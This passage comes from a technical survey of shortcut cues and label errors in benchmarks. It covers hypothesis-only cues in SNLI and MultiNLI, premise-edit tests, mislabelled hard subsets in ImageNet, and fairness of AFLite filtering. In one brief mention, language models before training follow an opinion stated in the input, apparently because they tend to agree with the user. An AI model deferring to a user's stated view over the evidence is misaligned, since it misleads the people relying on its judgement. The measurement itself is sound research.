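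The change is this abrupt only because every instance is equally clear. Suppose instead that the reading is 99% reliable for half of the instances and 75% reliable for the rest. The best predictor would follow the reading on the clear half and the cue on the other half, and would score 99.5% on the easy subset and 49.5% on the hard one. If only a tenth of the instances were unclear, the gap would shrink from 50 points to 10. This is the fallback model from the previous section with c, the probability of following the cue when stuck, set to 100%. The SNLI scores of the six models from 2016 to 2019 implied a c of about 90%, so by that calculation the models used the cues much as the best predictor would.

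Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive a general version of this rule for two labels. The best predictor for the training data adds a constant for the cue to the log-odds from the rest of the input:

log-odds(label 1 | whole input) = log-odds(label 1 | input without the cue) + λ_cue

λ_cue = log [ p(cue | label 1) / p(cue | label 0) ]

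This λ_cue is unrelated to HypoNLI's threshold. A cue that is right 80% of the time contributes log 4 (about 1.39). A reading contributes log 3 (1.10) if it is 75% reliable and log 9 (2.20) if it is 90% reliable, so only the 90% reliable reading outweighs the cue. The rule assumes that the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label, which is doubtful for negation because the effect of "not" on the label depends on the words around it.

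### Is it a fault to use the cue this way?

For tests of language understanding, Gardner and colleagues argue that a model that uses a correlation such as the one between "amazing" and positive reviews has learned about the people who wrote the data rather than about how words combine into meaning. They accept that this correlation is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately.

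Eisenstein replies that such correlations arise even when writers are unbiased. Suppose each sentence combines "is" or "isn't" with "great" or "disappointing". If people use "isn't" in 10% of positive sentences ("isn't disappointing") and 30% of negative ones ("isn't great"), then 75% of the sentences with "isn't" are negative, and 75% of those with "great" are positive. Both words would stop predicting the label only if people negated exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones. Even then, changing either word would reverse the sentiment, so a competent reader would still have to attend to both.

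Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, go further and argue that some of these correlations are desirable. Text leaves much unsaid, so readers need default assumptions. In 2022, the sensible answer to "who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, but adding the context "The year 2019" would change the answer. They also doubt that balancing a dataset can remove every misleading correlation. If a training set contains "very good" and "not bad" as positive and "very bad" and "not good" as negative, no single word predicts the label. A model could still memorize the word pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing ever longer word combinations would eventually leave nothing to learn.

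Schwartz and Stanovsky limit this defence in two ways. They want models to avoid defaults based on social stereotypes, and they would prefer an unsure model to abstain or ask for more information. A RoBERTa model trained on film reviews rated the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, although the surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant.

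The case for defaults is weaker in NLI, because the label "neutral" already covers premises that leave the question open. A model needs a default only when it can't work out how the sentences are related, or when the gold label is disputable. Many of the defaults also don't reflect knowledge about the world. "Video games" suggests contradiction only because of how workers responded to photo captions, so using it raises the score on SNLI but could cause errors on other data. For cues like this, Gardner and colleagues' verdict seems right if the aim is to measure understanding. But the gap doesn't show that the model ignored the premise, since it may have read the premise and still had low confidence in any label.

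Negation needs a different standard. Joshi and colleagues describe each feature by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question.

A director's name in a film review is rarely necessary or sufficient for determining the label. Negation is often necessary but not sufficient. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", but if "not" is blanked out, nobody can tell the correct label. A good model's answer must therefore depend on "not", and a model is at fault only if it predicts contradiction without considering the other words.

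### Changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

We can directly test whether a model reads the premise by changing the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the correct label changes. A model that uses only the hypothesis will give the same answer to both versions, so it can't be right on both.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested RoBERTa on SNLI pairs with rewritten premises. Trained on SNLI, the model labelled 91% of the original test set correctly, compared with 70% for a version that saw only the hypotheses. To find pairs likely to contain cues, they chose ones that either the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model given both sentences had labelled correctly. One of them rewrote the premises by hand, and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the original or intended label. Their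 agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In one example, the original premise has a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the edited one has her riding it through the Sahara. The hypothesis, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", changes from a contradiction to an entailment. There were 50 edits for each of the six possible changes of label, and RoBERTa's accuracy on them was:

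| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

Another 300 examples came from a related task in which an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For instance, if a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, "He is browsing a menu" makes it less likely that he is eating. Srikanth and Rudinger kept the added sentence and edited the hypothesis so that the sentence had the opposite effect. After the edits, a RoBERTa model trained on this task got 76% right when the sentence made the hypothesis more likely and 75% when it made the hypothesis less likely.

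They also tested bag-of-words models to check that the edits had not introduced words that gave away the new label. These models scored only 16% on the SNLI examples and 24% on the others. The scores are low partly because many of the examples were selected from originals that such a model had labelled correctly, so giving the same answer after the edit would be wrong.

RoBERTa clearly used the premise, but it averaged 73% on the edited SNLI pairs, well below its 91% on the ordinary test set and close to the 75.8% that Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa scored on HypoNLI's hard subset. Despite this drop, Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that models make good use of the premise. Liu and colleagues took a more critical view of such scores, but the two views are compatible, because a model can use the premise most of the time and still make more mistakes when the cues are misleading.

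Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment (21 of 50 examples). The 95% interval is about 29% to 56%, so chance alone doesn't explain the low score. RoBERTa could recognize entailment in other edited pairs, since it scored 90% on those that had been contradictions. The experiment doesn't show whether it kept answering "neutral" because of cues in the hypothesis, such as a purpose clause, or whether these hypotheses require a harder inference because the new premise has to support a detail the writer had made up.

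In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea by taking the new premise from a random instance. For example, "The other men were shuffled around" might be paired with the premise "The dog barked", and the correct label would almost certainly be neutral. They considered only instances that the model had not labeled neutral before the swap, and measured how often its answer changed. The same method works for other tasks with paired inputs, such as questions about a text or an image. They checked 50 new pairs from each of ten datasets, and the correct answer had changed as expected in 92% to 100% of them.

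Reliance on part of the input depended on the task and dataset. Even where a partial-input classifier did well, only some models used the cues. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, adding more examples to the prompt raised its accuracy but made its answers change less often after a swap. Perhaps it picked up cues from the examples, which would help on ordinary test data. But this test is less demanding than one with hand-edited premises, because a random premise is usually about something else, so a model can pass by detecting the change of topic without understanding either sentence.

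### Comparing with instances that lack the cue

To test whether a cue influences a model, Ravuru and Srivastava take instances that contain the cue but have a gold label other than the one associated with it, and count how often the model wrongly predicts the cue's label. They compare this with how often the model predicts that label for instances without the cue. For example, if negation misleads a model, it should predict contradiction more often for entailed and neutral hypotheses with a negation than when there is none.

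All ten of their MultiNLI cues passed this stage for both BERT and RoBERTa. But the two groups contain different sentences, and those with the cue may simply be more difficult, so Ravuru and Srivastava added the label-preserving edits described earlier. One of the ten cues failed that second test for BERT, and four failed it for RoBERTa. Of those four, three had estimated effects of less than 3 points, and the other had only 27 edited pairs, too few for a reliable test.

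Deleting "not" usually changes the label, so a language model makes the edits by rephrasing the sentence instead. A human reviewer still found that 5 of 50 accepted NLI edits had shifted the meaning, for example from "never" to "rarely". When an instance contained several cues, the edit usually removed them together, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of any one cue.

Removing negation from 421 hypotheses lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by about 8 points on average. This is evidence that the models used negation, but not that they used it badly, because even the best possible predictor's probabilities would fall. Under Matton and colleagues' formula, removing a cue that is right 80% of the time lowers the probability of its label from 80% to 50% if the rest of the input is uninformative. If the rest of the input already makes the label 99% probable, the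 drop is less than 1 point. An average of 8 points could come from moderate effects on many instances or from large effects on a few unclear ones. Reporting the drop separately for pairs that people find clear and unclear would help distinguish these possibilities.

The same procedure does not always find an effect. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 groups of words in film reviews, mostly words that express praise or criticism. None of the groups significantly affected BERT's predictions when the edits preserved the sentiment. Words like "amazing" may therefore correlate strongly with the label without a model depending on any one of them.

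### Reassigning the cue within the same items

The cleanest control uses the same items in every subset and changes only which cue goes with which item. Matton and colleagues asked six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to judge 2,600 solutions to math problems, half of them correct. Each solution ended with an opinion, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the training data, 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones ended with this sentence. The rest ended with a sentence that called the solution correct or said the writer was unsure.

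They then tested the models on three versions of the same 2,600 solutions. The matched version kept the proportions from training, the reversed version swapped them between correct and incorrect solutions, and in the balanced version the opinion was unrelated to correctness. Because all three versions have the same solutions and labels, neither difficulty nor label mix can explain a difference in scores.

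A second task was to distinguish attorneys from paralegals in 582 biographies, with the person's gender as the cue. For this task, a language model rewrote names and pronouns where necessary. The scores below are for models that learned to predict only the answer. Each score is the chance that a model ranks a random item of one class above a random item of the other, so random guessing would score 0.5.

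| | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, informative cue in training | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.077 |
| Mathematics, uninformative cue in training | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, informative cue in training | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Occupation, uninformative cue in training | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.945 |

On the reversed mathematics solutions, the models trained with an informative cue were right 6.4% of the time, barely above the 5% they would have scored by always following the opinion. Following the opinion may have been nearly the best strategy on the training data, where it favoured one answer by odds of 19 to 1 and the solutions were hard to judge. Biographies are easier to classify, and the cue influenced the models less there, even though it was equally strong. This fits the earlier example, in which better reading reduced the gap.

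Matton and colleagues also measured how well each model could read the rest of the input. They averaged its predictions over versions of the same item, one for each possible cue, which removes the cue's effect on the ranking if their independence assumption holds. The occupation models then scored 0.945, about the same as those trained with an uninformative cue, so they could read the biographies well even though they had done worse than guessing on the reversed version. The mathematics models scored only 0.676, compared with about 0.79 after training with an uninformative cue. The opinions seem to have kept these models from learning to judge the solutions as accurately.

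A model can depend on a cue without having learned it from the task's training data. Before this training, the same six models scored 0.948 on the matched mathematics solutions and 0.113 on the reversed ones, presumably because they tended to agree with the user. The gap was much smaller on the biographies, where they scored 0.814 on the matched subset and 0.762 on the reversed one.

This control works only if researchers can change the cue without changing the correct answer. Replacing an opinion about a solution doesn't affect whether the solution is correct, but adding "no" to a hypothesis often changes its label. For negation in SNLI, the closest equivalent would be to write two versions of each hypothesis with the same meaning, one with a negation and one without.

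## How many hard instances are mislabelled or ambiguous?

Even a model that never makes a mistake can score lower on the hard subset than on the easy one if some gold labels are wrong. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses contain a cue for contradiction, and 850 of them really are contradictions. If a random 5% of the 1,000 get one of the two wrong labels, about 42 of the 850 contradictions move to the hard subset because their gold labels now conflict with the cue. About 8 of the other 150 are also mislabelled. Half of these are labelled as contradictions and move to the easy subset, while the other half stay in the hard one.

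The hard subset then has about 189 instances, and 24.5% of them are mislabelled, compared with 0.5% of the easy subset. A perfect model would score 75.5% on the hard subset and 99.5% on the easy one. The more reliable the cue, the larger this effect, because fewer genuine exceptions dilute the errors:

| Invented example: cue is truly right in | Hard instances | Mislabelled, hard | Mislabelled, easy | Perfect model's gap |
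|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 328 | 13.0% | 1.1% | 11.9 points |
| 85% | 189 | 24.5% | 0.5% | 24.0 points |
| 95% | 96 | 50.6% | 0.1% | 50.5 points |

Raising the threshold λ selects more reliable cues, so it can also raise the share of wrong labels in the hard subset.

This is an illustration, not an estimate for SNLI, because we don't know that 5% of SNLI's labels are wrong, and real errors are not random. Annotators may also wrongly choose the label associated with the cue. If 50 of the 150 other instances were mislabelled "contradiction" and there were no other errors, all 50 would be in the easy subset. A perfect model would score 94.4% on the easy subset and 100% on the hard one.

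RoBERTa scored 98.9% and 75.8% on HypoNLI's easy and hard SNLI subsets, close to the perfect model's 99.5% and 75.5%. It probably still made many real mistakes, since it scored only 73% on Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten pairs, which had fresh labels. We can't tell from the two HypoNLI scores alone how much of the gap between them comes from such mistakes and how much from wrong labels.

### Images that every classifier gets wrong

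The most detailed measurements of this effect come from image classification. Benchmark builders often make a hard test set with a failure screen, which keeps only the instances that one or more chosen models get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) applied hundreds of these screens to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Two separate groups had already relabelled these images. Guo mainly used the relabelling in which annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. An original label counts as wrong if no box contains that kind of object.

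By this standard, 11.1% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong, the share is 61%, excluding 59 images on which the annotators were unsure. The other relabelling gives 69%.

Guo relates the error rate after a screen to three other quantities:

θ = πc/f

Here θ is the share of surviving images with a wrong label, π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and f is the share of all images that survive. If π is 11.1%, f is 3.8% and θ is 61%, c must be about 21%. Only about 1.6% of the correctly labelled images survive, so an image is roughly 13 times as likely to survive if its label is wrong. The formula also fits the invented cue split, where π is 5%, c is 92.5% and f is 18.9%, which gives a θ of 24.5%.

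Each time the share of images that pass the screen halves, the share of wrong labels among them rises by a factor of about 1.4. The factor is 1.34 when the stricter screen requires more models to fail, and 1.49 when it requires one model to fail on more crops of the same image. For example, a single ResNet-50 gets 23.5% of the images wrong, and 28% of those have a wrong label. Requiring more models to fail reduces the 23.5% to 3.8%, which is about 2.6 halvings. Multiplying 28% by 1.34 for each halving gives about 60%, close to the 61% that Guo measured.

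Most of the correctly labelled survivors are not clearly difficult either. Another 26% of the survivors have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have named one of the others. Only 11% are the kind of image that a screen for difficulty is meant to find, with a correct label, a single object and no model naming anything in the picture.

### Screens that collect fewer errors

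Selecting images that models get wrong does not always produce a test set full of wrong labels. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, from which people then selected clear images of single objects. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, checked a sample of 200 images and could decide on 140. The annotator judged 10% of those 140 to be mislabelled (95% interval 5% to 16%), which is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet itself. Depending on the 60 undecided images, the true share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

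ImageNet-A's screen also restricts models to 200 classes. When Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet's validation images, 24.1% of the images that passed had a wrong label, compared with the 60.4% expected from the usual relationship. Restricting the classes prevents many of the classifier's mistakes, so fewer images pass, but it prevents mistakes on correctly and wrongly labelled images at similar rates.

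Wrong labels may also have little effect on how models compare. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that a classifier got wrong at all 324 zoom settings tried. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo rescored 103 models on the images that contain an ImageNet class, accepting only the classes that annotators had found in each image. The best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, and no top-ten model moved more than two places in the ranking. The best model gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost credit for 13% of its original successes, where its answer named an object that was not in the image.

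### Cue splits are a different selection

HypoNLI's hard subset comes from a cue split, which compares the gold label only with the listed patterns. A wrong label ends up in the hard subset if it conflicts with them, whatever any model answers. A failure screen instead depends on what models answer after seeing the whole input, so a mislabelled example is likely to be kept if good models reject its label. Both kinds of selection can collect errors, but because they select differently, Guo's 1.4 can't be applied to HypoNLI. SNLI-hard lies between the two, since it contains the examples that a classifier got wrong after seeing only the hypothesis.

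Guo's analysis of VQA-CE, which sorts questions about images by mined rules, is the closest direct measurement for a cue split. Ten people answered each question, and Guo calls the official answer disputed if fewer than half of them gave it. The official answer is disputed for 40.2% of the counterexamples, 19.2% of all the questions and 9.9% of the easy ones.

A disputed answer may still be correct, though. The type of question may also explain much of the difference, since 0.2% of yes-or-no questions have a disputed answer, compared with 20% of questions about numbers and 34% of the rest. Yes-or-no questions are probably rare among the counterexamples because they have only two likely answers, and with more than a million rules, at least one matching rule will usually be right. It would be fairer to compare each type of question separately.

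### Annotator agreement on hard text

In NLI, people also agree less about the instances that models find hard. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered the SNLI and MultiNLI validation sets with each of 18 language models in turn. They trained many weak classifiers on a model's internal representations of the sentence pairs, removed the pairs that most of the classifiers labelled correctly, and repeated this on the rest. With one of the strongest models as the filter, none of the 18 scored above 45% on the remaining MultiNLI pairs, although most scored 80% to 91% on the full set.

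The stronger the filter, the less the five original annotators had agreed on the remaining pairs. Agreement was consistently high on the pairs removed in the first round. Stronger filters did not keep consistently fewer pairs, so the decline in agreement did not depend only on how many survived, as it mostly did in Guo's ImageNet screens. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. (The ranking of the models also changed with the filter.)

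Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, found only 30 pairs that all their NLI models got wrong, among about 9,900 from SNLI and MultiNLI. Of those 30, 66% had high variation in their human labels. In one pair, the premise has a man and a lady signing copies of books, and the hypothesis is "Two people sign copies of their latest novel". Three of five annotators chose entailment, presumably because people usually sign books they have written. But the premise doesn't say that the book is a novel or their latest, so "neutral" is at least as defensible.

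Cue-based subsets may have the same problem. The lower human accuracy on Nie, Wang and Bansal's misleading SNLI pairs could come from harder or more ambiguous sentences, or from more wrong labels.

### Telling errors from legitimate disagreement

Low agreement has at least two causes, and collecting more labels can help separate them. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, obtained 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Two of the SNLI pairs, both originally labelled entailment, turned out very differently:

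- The premise shows a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment, so the original label looks like an error.
- The premise shows a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". The new annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral. Either label is reasonable, and more votes would not settle the matter.

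The most common label changed for 25% of the relabelled SNLI pairs and 32% of the relabelled MultiNLI pairs, or about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. The total could be higher, because the researchers did not relabel pairs on which at least four people had agreed. But some of the new labels may have won by only a few votes, so they aren't always clearly right.

Another method is to ask people to explain their labels and later reconsider them. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators label 500 of the low-agreement MultiNLI pairs. They could choose more than one label and wrote a reason for each. At least a month later, the same people judged all the reasons without seeing who had written them. A label counts as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own reasons for it.

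For instance, in one pair the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but later rejected that argument because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum, which left neutral as the only label. Counting each label once per pair, the annotators proposed 878 labels, of which 129 (15%) turned out to be errors. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per pair, so much of the disagreement was legitimate. But these pairs are unusually contentious, so the 15% does not apply to MultiNLI as a whole.

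Annotators can also agree on a label that depends on a convention. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) discusses an SNLI pair whose premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd and whose hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road." All five annotators chose contradiction, because SNLI treats both sentences as descriptions of the same scene. Without that assumption, the label would be neutral. Neither checking for low agreement nor taking a majority vote would reveal this problem, and a model that reads the sentences as separate events would be marked wrong.

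### Is a split by training dynamics difficult or mislabelled?

Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2024), in *How Hard is this Test Set?*, divided the SNLI test set and a MultiNLI development set into three levels of difficulty by observing how a model learned each instance. They trained RoBERTa on the evaluation data themselves for five passes, once with both sentences and once with only the hypotheses. For each version, they recorded four measures:

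- the model's average confidence in the gold label;
- how much that confidence varied between passes;
- how often the model was right;
- the average margin between its score for the gold label and its highest score for another label.

They then grouped instances with similar values and called the group with the lowest average confidence "hard". This group contains 12% of the SNLI instances and 10% of the MultiNLI ones. An ordinary RoBERTa trained on the training data scored 56% and 53% on these hard instances, compared with 97% and 94% on the easy ones.

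A version given only the hypotheses scored just 38% and 39% on the hard instances. Negation, word overlap and other common cues were also not significantly related to the labels there. Cosma and colleagues take this as a sign that the hard level contains more realistic tests of understanding. But random wrong labels would produce the same results, since they would also break the link between cues and labels. The margin in their list was originally a tool for finding mislabelled training data.

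They also sorted the training data this way and trained RoBERTa on the hard part alone. With SNLI, it scored 32% on a separate NLI test, about the same as guessing. It scored between 32% and 33% on five of the test's six parts and 0% on the sixth, which suggests that it gave nearly every pair the same label. The training may therefore have failed, so the low score is weak evidence that many of the labels were wrong. With MultiNLI, training on the hard part gave 47%, so at least some of those labels were useful.

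DeBERTa, a stronger language model, got about 64% of the hard SNLI instances and 65% of the hard MultiNLI instances right. If it did not reproduce the annotators' mistakes, at most about 36% of the labels could be wrong. The published examples include both correctly labelled and apparently mislabelled instances. In one from MultiNLI, the premise is "I'm not interested in tactics, Al." and the hypothesis is "Al is very interested in tactics." The gold label, neutral, is right because the speaker is talking to Al. In another, the premise is a question that Severn asks about four children, and the hypothesis is "You have to ask Severn about the four Jarvis children." The gold label is contradiction, but neutral seems better.

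Ambiguity probably contributes too. The hard level contains relatively many neutral instances, and *GeoHard* (2024) reports that human labels vary most for that class. In SNLI, the entropy of an instance's human labels, which is zero if everyone agrees, averages 0.52 for neutral, 0.35 for entailment and 0.28 for contradiction. The hard level therefore seems to be a mixture, in proportions that can't be determined from training dynamics. Cosma and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable for identifying mislabelled instances without manual checks.

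### Checking HypoNLI against relabelled data

Researchers could measure part of the labelling error in HypoNLI's hard subset without collecting new labels. Liu and colleagues drew one easy and one hard subset from the MultiNLI development set for genres seen in training, and Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 new labels for each instance they sampled from the same set. Matching the two would show which of the 410 hard instances were relabelled and how many of their labels changed. Neither paper reports this comparison.

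If the hard instances resemble the rest of the development set, about 67 of them should have new labels, and the majority label should have changed for about 21. If 5% of all labels are wrong at random, as in the opening example, about 64 of the 410 hard instances (16%) should be mislabelled. This estimate assumes one cue per instance and infers the cues' reliability from the subset sizes. Finding about 64 changed majority labels would support the idea that errors are concentrated in the hard subset. Finding about 21 would be weaker evidence against it, because the comparison misses errors in pairs on which at least four of the original annotators agreed.

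For SNLI, researchers would first have to apply HypoNLI's patterns to the development set, because the relabelled pairs come from that set and HypoNLI's SNLI subsets come from the test set.

For classifier-based splits, the scores of newer models again give a rough upper limit. Judging by GPT-4o and OLMo 3 32B, at most about 14% of the hard SNLI sample and 13% of the hard MultiNLI instances are mislabelled. The true shares could be higher if these models reproduce wrong labels, which they might if they saw the datasets in training. HypoNLI's cues are stronger, so its hard subsets could contain a larger share of mislabelled instances.

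### Correcting labels or accepting several

The surest remedy is to relabel the hard subset, which is feasible because it is small. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, each annotator spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining 500 pairs and another 15 hours judging the explanations. At that pace, HypoNLI's 327 hard SNLI instances would take each annotator about 27 hours. At least a sample of the easy subset also needs checking, because correcting only the hard labels would miss errors that favour the cue. The instances then have to be sorted again, which in the opening example would return about 42 contradictions to the easy subset.

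*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the instances checked in two datasets for translating English into formal logic. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of language models by 11 to 23 points, compared with the 1 point that the best model gained on part of ImageNet-Hard. The paper also describes how a language model can reduce reviewers' work by directing them to the instances most likely to contain errors.

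If a pair has more than one reasonable label, choosing a single "correct" one doesn't help. An evaluator could accept any label that survives review, or compare the model's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each label, as both Phang and colleagues and Nie, Zhou and Bansal recommend. Accepting several labels raises the accuracy of random guessing, to 50% if an average of 1.5 of the three labels are accepted. If a cue points to one accepted label but not to another, the instance is neither clearly easy nor clearly hard, so such instances could form a separate group.

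Builders can also check instances before releasing a benchmark. AdVQA contains questions people wrote to fool a model, and its builders kept a question only if at least two other people judged it answerable from the image. In AdVQA, 10.5% of questions have a disputed answer, by a nearly identical definition, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. Guo suggests that this check removed ambiguous questions, although AdVQA also uses different images.

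A hard test set can remain hard after images with doubtful labels are removed. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept only the 444 that both relabelings confirmed as showing a single, correctly labelled object. The 36 other models tested averaged 22% on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444 confirmed ones, still far below their 79% average on the whole validation set.

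## Is a hard subset fair to models it was not built for?

Suppose models A and B each get 200 of 1,000 test instances wrong, and 100 of those instances are the same for both. If an evaluator builds a hard subset from A's 200 mistakes, A scores 0% on it and B scores 50%. If the evaluator uses B's mistakes instead, the scores swap. Both models are 80% accurate on the full test set, but each subset makes the model it was built from look much worse than the other.

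Evaluators can leave the screening model out of the comparison, but models that resemble it may still be at a disadvantage. Phang and colleagues measured this in the filtering experiments described earlier, which used the AFLite algorithm.

### How rankings change with the screening model

Other researchers had used AFLite on whole datasets, before dividing them into training and test data. Phang and colleagues adapted it so that its classifiers learn only from training data. The procedure has five steps:

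1. Train the screening model on a small part of the training data (10% for SNLI and MultiNLI), then use it to convert every training and evaluation instance into a list of numbers, its internal representation.
2. Split the remaining training instances at random many times. For each split, train a simple classifier on one part and have it label the other part, along with all the remaining evaluation instances.
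3. For each instance, calculate the share of these labels that are correct.
4. Remove every evaluation instance whose share reaches a threshold. Also remove the most predictable training instances, up to a fixed number.
5. Repeat from step 2 until few training instances qualify for removal.

For most models, the first round alone removed more than half of the evaluation instances.

The experiments used SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Each of the 18 language models, the newest from 2021, served in turn as the screening model, and separately trained versions of all 18 were then evaluated on the filtered tests.

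Stronger screening models produced harder tests for nearly every model. One of these was the filtered MultiNLI test, on which no model scored above 45%. But the ranking of the models also changed with the screening model. A model did especially badly when it shared a base model (the pretrained network both started from) with the screening model. In those cases, almost every model fell several places from its rank on the full test, and none rose.

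Phang and colleagues offer a more benign explanation for the unstable rankings. A strong filter leaves mostly instances that are difficult for every model, so all the scores approach chance and small differences decide the order. Scores on the filtered NLI tests fell between about 35% and 45%. If 18 models were spread evenly over that range, adjacent models would differ by about 0.6 points, or six answers in 1,000. The results on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fit this explanation, since scores there stayed well above chance and better models still tended to rank higher, although the order varied.

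However, noise can't easily explain the effect of sharing a base model. If filtering had only shuffled the rankings, models in the lower half would have risen more often than they fell. This disadvantage therefore seems real, even if much of the other movement was chance.

A similar problem can arise when people write new test items to fool a particular model. ANLI, an NLI dataset from 2020, has three rounds of such items. The writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the other two. Most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested scored near chance on the last two rounds, but the large version of RoBERTa scored well below chance, partly because the writers were looking for items that RoBERTa got wrong. Phang and colleagues recommend testing many different models on such data, and not measuring how hard the data is by the score of the model the writers tried to fool.

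### Selecting instances without a model's answers

In HypoNLI, no model's mistakes affect which instances are hard, so if two models have learned the same patterns equally well, their performance should drop by about the same amount on the hard subset, whatever base model they started from.

The only model SNLI-hard depends on is fastText, which is not given the premise. FastText would score 0% on that subset. A language model that takes both sentences as input has much less in common with fastText than with another language model, so we expect the disadvantage to be smaller than with AFLite.

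When the filter is a strong model, it may also remove the instances that a cue-based subset is meant to collect. On three of the four tasks, the weakest models that Phang and colleagues tested scored slightly better as the filter became stronger. One of their explanations is that weak models rely on simple rules, so a weak filter keeps the instances that break those rules, and these also mislead other weak models. A stronger filter labels many of these instances correctly and removes them. An evaluator testing whether a model treats "no" as a sign of contradiction could then have few instances to use.

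Pattern-based subsets still depend on the dataset in which the patterns were common. A model trained on SNLI has had many chances to learn that "video games" suggests contradiction, but a general language model given only an instruction may never have learned the association. Even if its easy-hard gap is small, it may rely heavily on cues that nobody tested.

### How well cues transfer between datasets

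Proebsting and Poliak measured how far cues carry over from one dataset to another. They tested each of their premise-free BERT classifiers on SNLI's hypotheses and on those written by Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4:

| Training data | SNLI | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
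| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Every classifier did better than the 33% expected from guessing, even on hypotheses from a different writer, so the datasets share some cues. "Sleeping" indicates contradiction with a probability of 0.84 in SNLI and 0.91 in the GPT-4 data. "To" and "for" indicate neutral in both datasets, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.89 in the GPT-4 data but much less strongly in SNLI. The classifier trained on SNLI did even better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's, presumably because GPT-4 used some of the same cues more consistently.

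Other cues are specific to one model's data. "Cat" and "actually" are among the most frequent strong cues for contradiction in the Llama 2 data, as are "sitting" and "bench" in the Mistral data. Proebsting and Poliak found that many of the cues appear in the instructions they gave the models, so the models may have copied them.

A classifier's training data can therefore greatly change the hard subset. Suppose we split the 6,525 GPT-4 evaluation pairs by whether one of these classifiers labels them correctly. The hard subset would contain 4% of the pairs (about 260) using the classifier trained on GPT-4's own hypotheses, 12% using the one trained on SNLI, and 28% (about 1,800) using the one trained on Mistral's hypotheses. For a model trained on hypotheses written by GPT-4, the subset based on GPT-4's cues is the most relevant, although it is also the smallest.

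### Separating patterns in a benchmark from prior knowledge

Many recent benchmarks have no training data to search for cues, so Brown and colleagues developed the Test-set Stress-Test, which measures how much a model could learn from patterns in the test set itself.

They divided each benchmark's questions at random into five parts. They trained Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model from 2024, on the questions and answers in four parts and tested it on the fifth, without showing it the images or videos. They did this five times, testing on a different part each time, so that every question was answered by a version of the model that had not trained on it. They then compared these scores with the model's scores before this training.

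The model's score before training shows what it can answer from knowledge it already has, and the increase after training shows what it learned from patterns in the other questions.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change | GPT-4o without images or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
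| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
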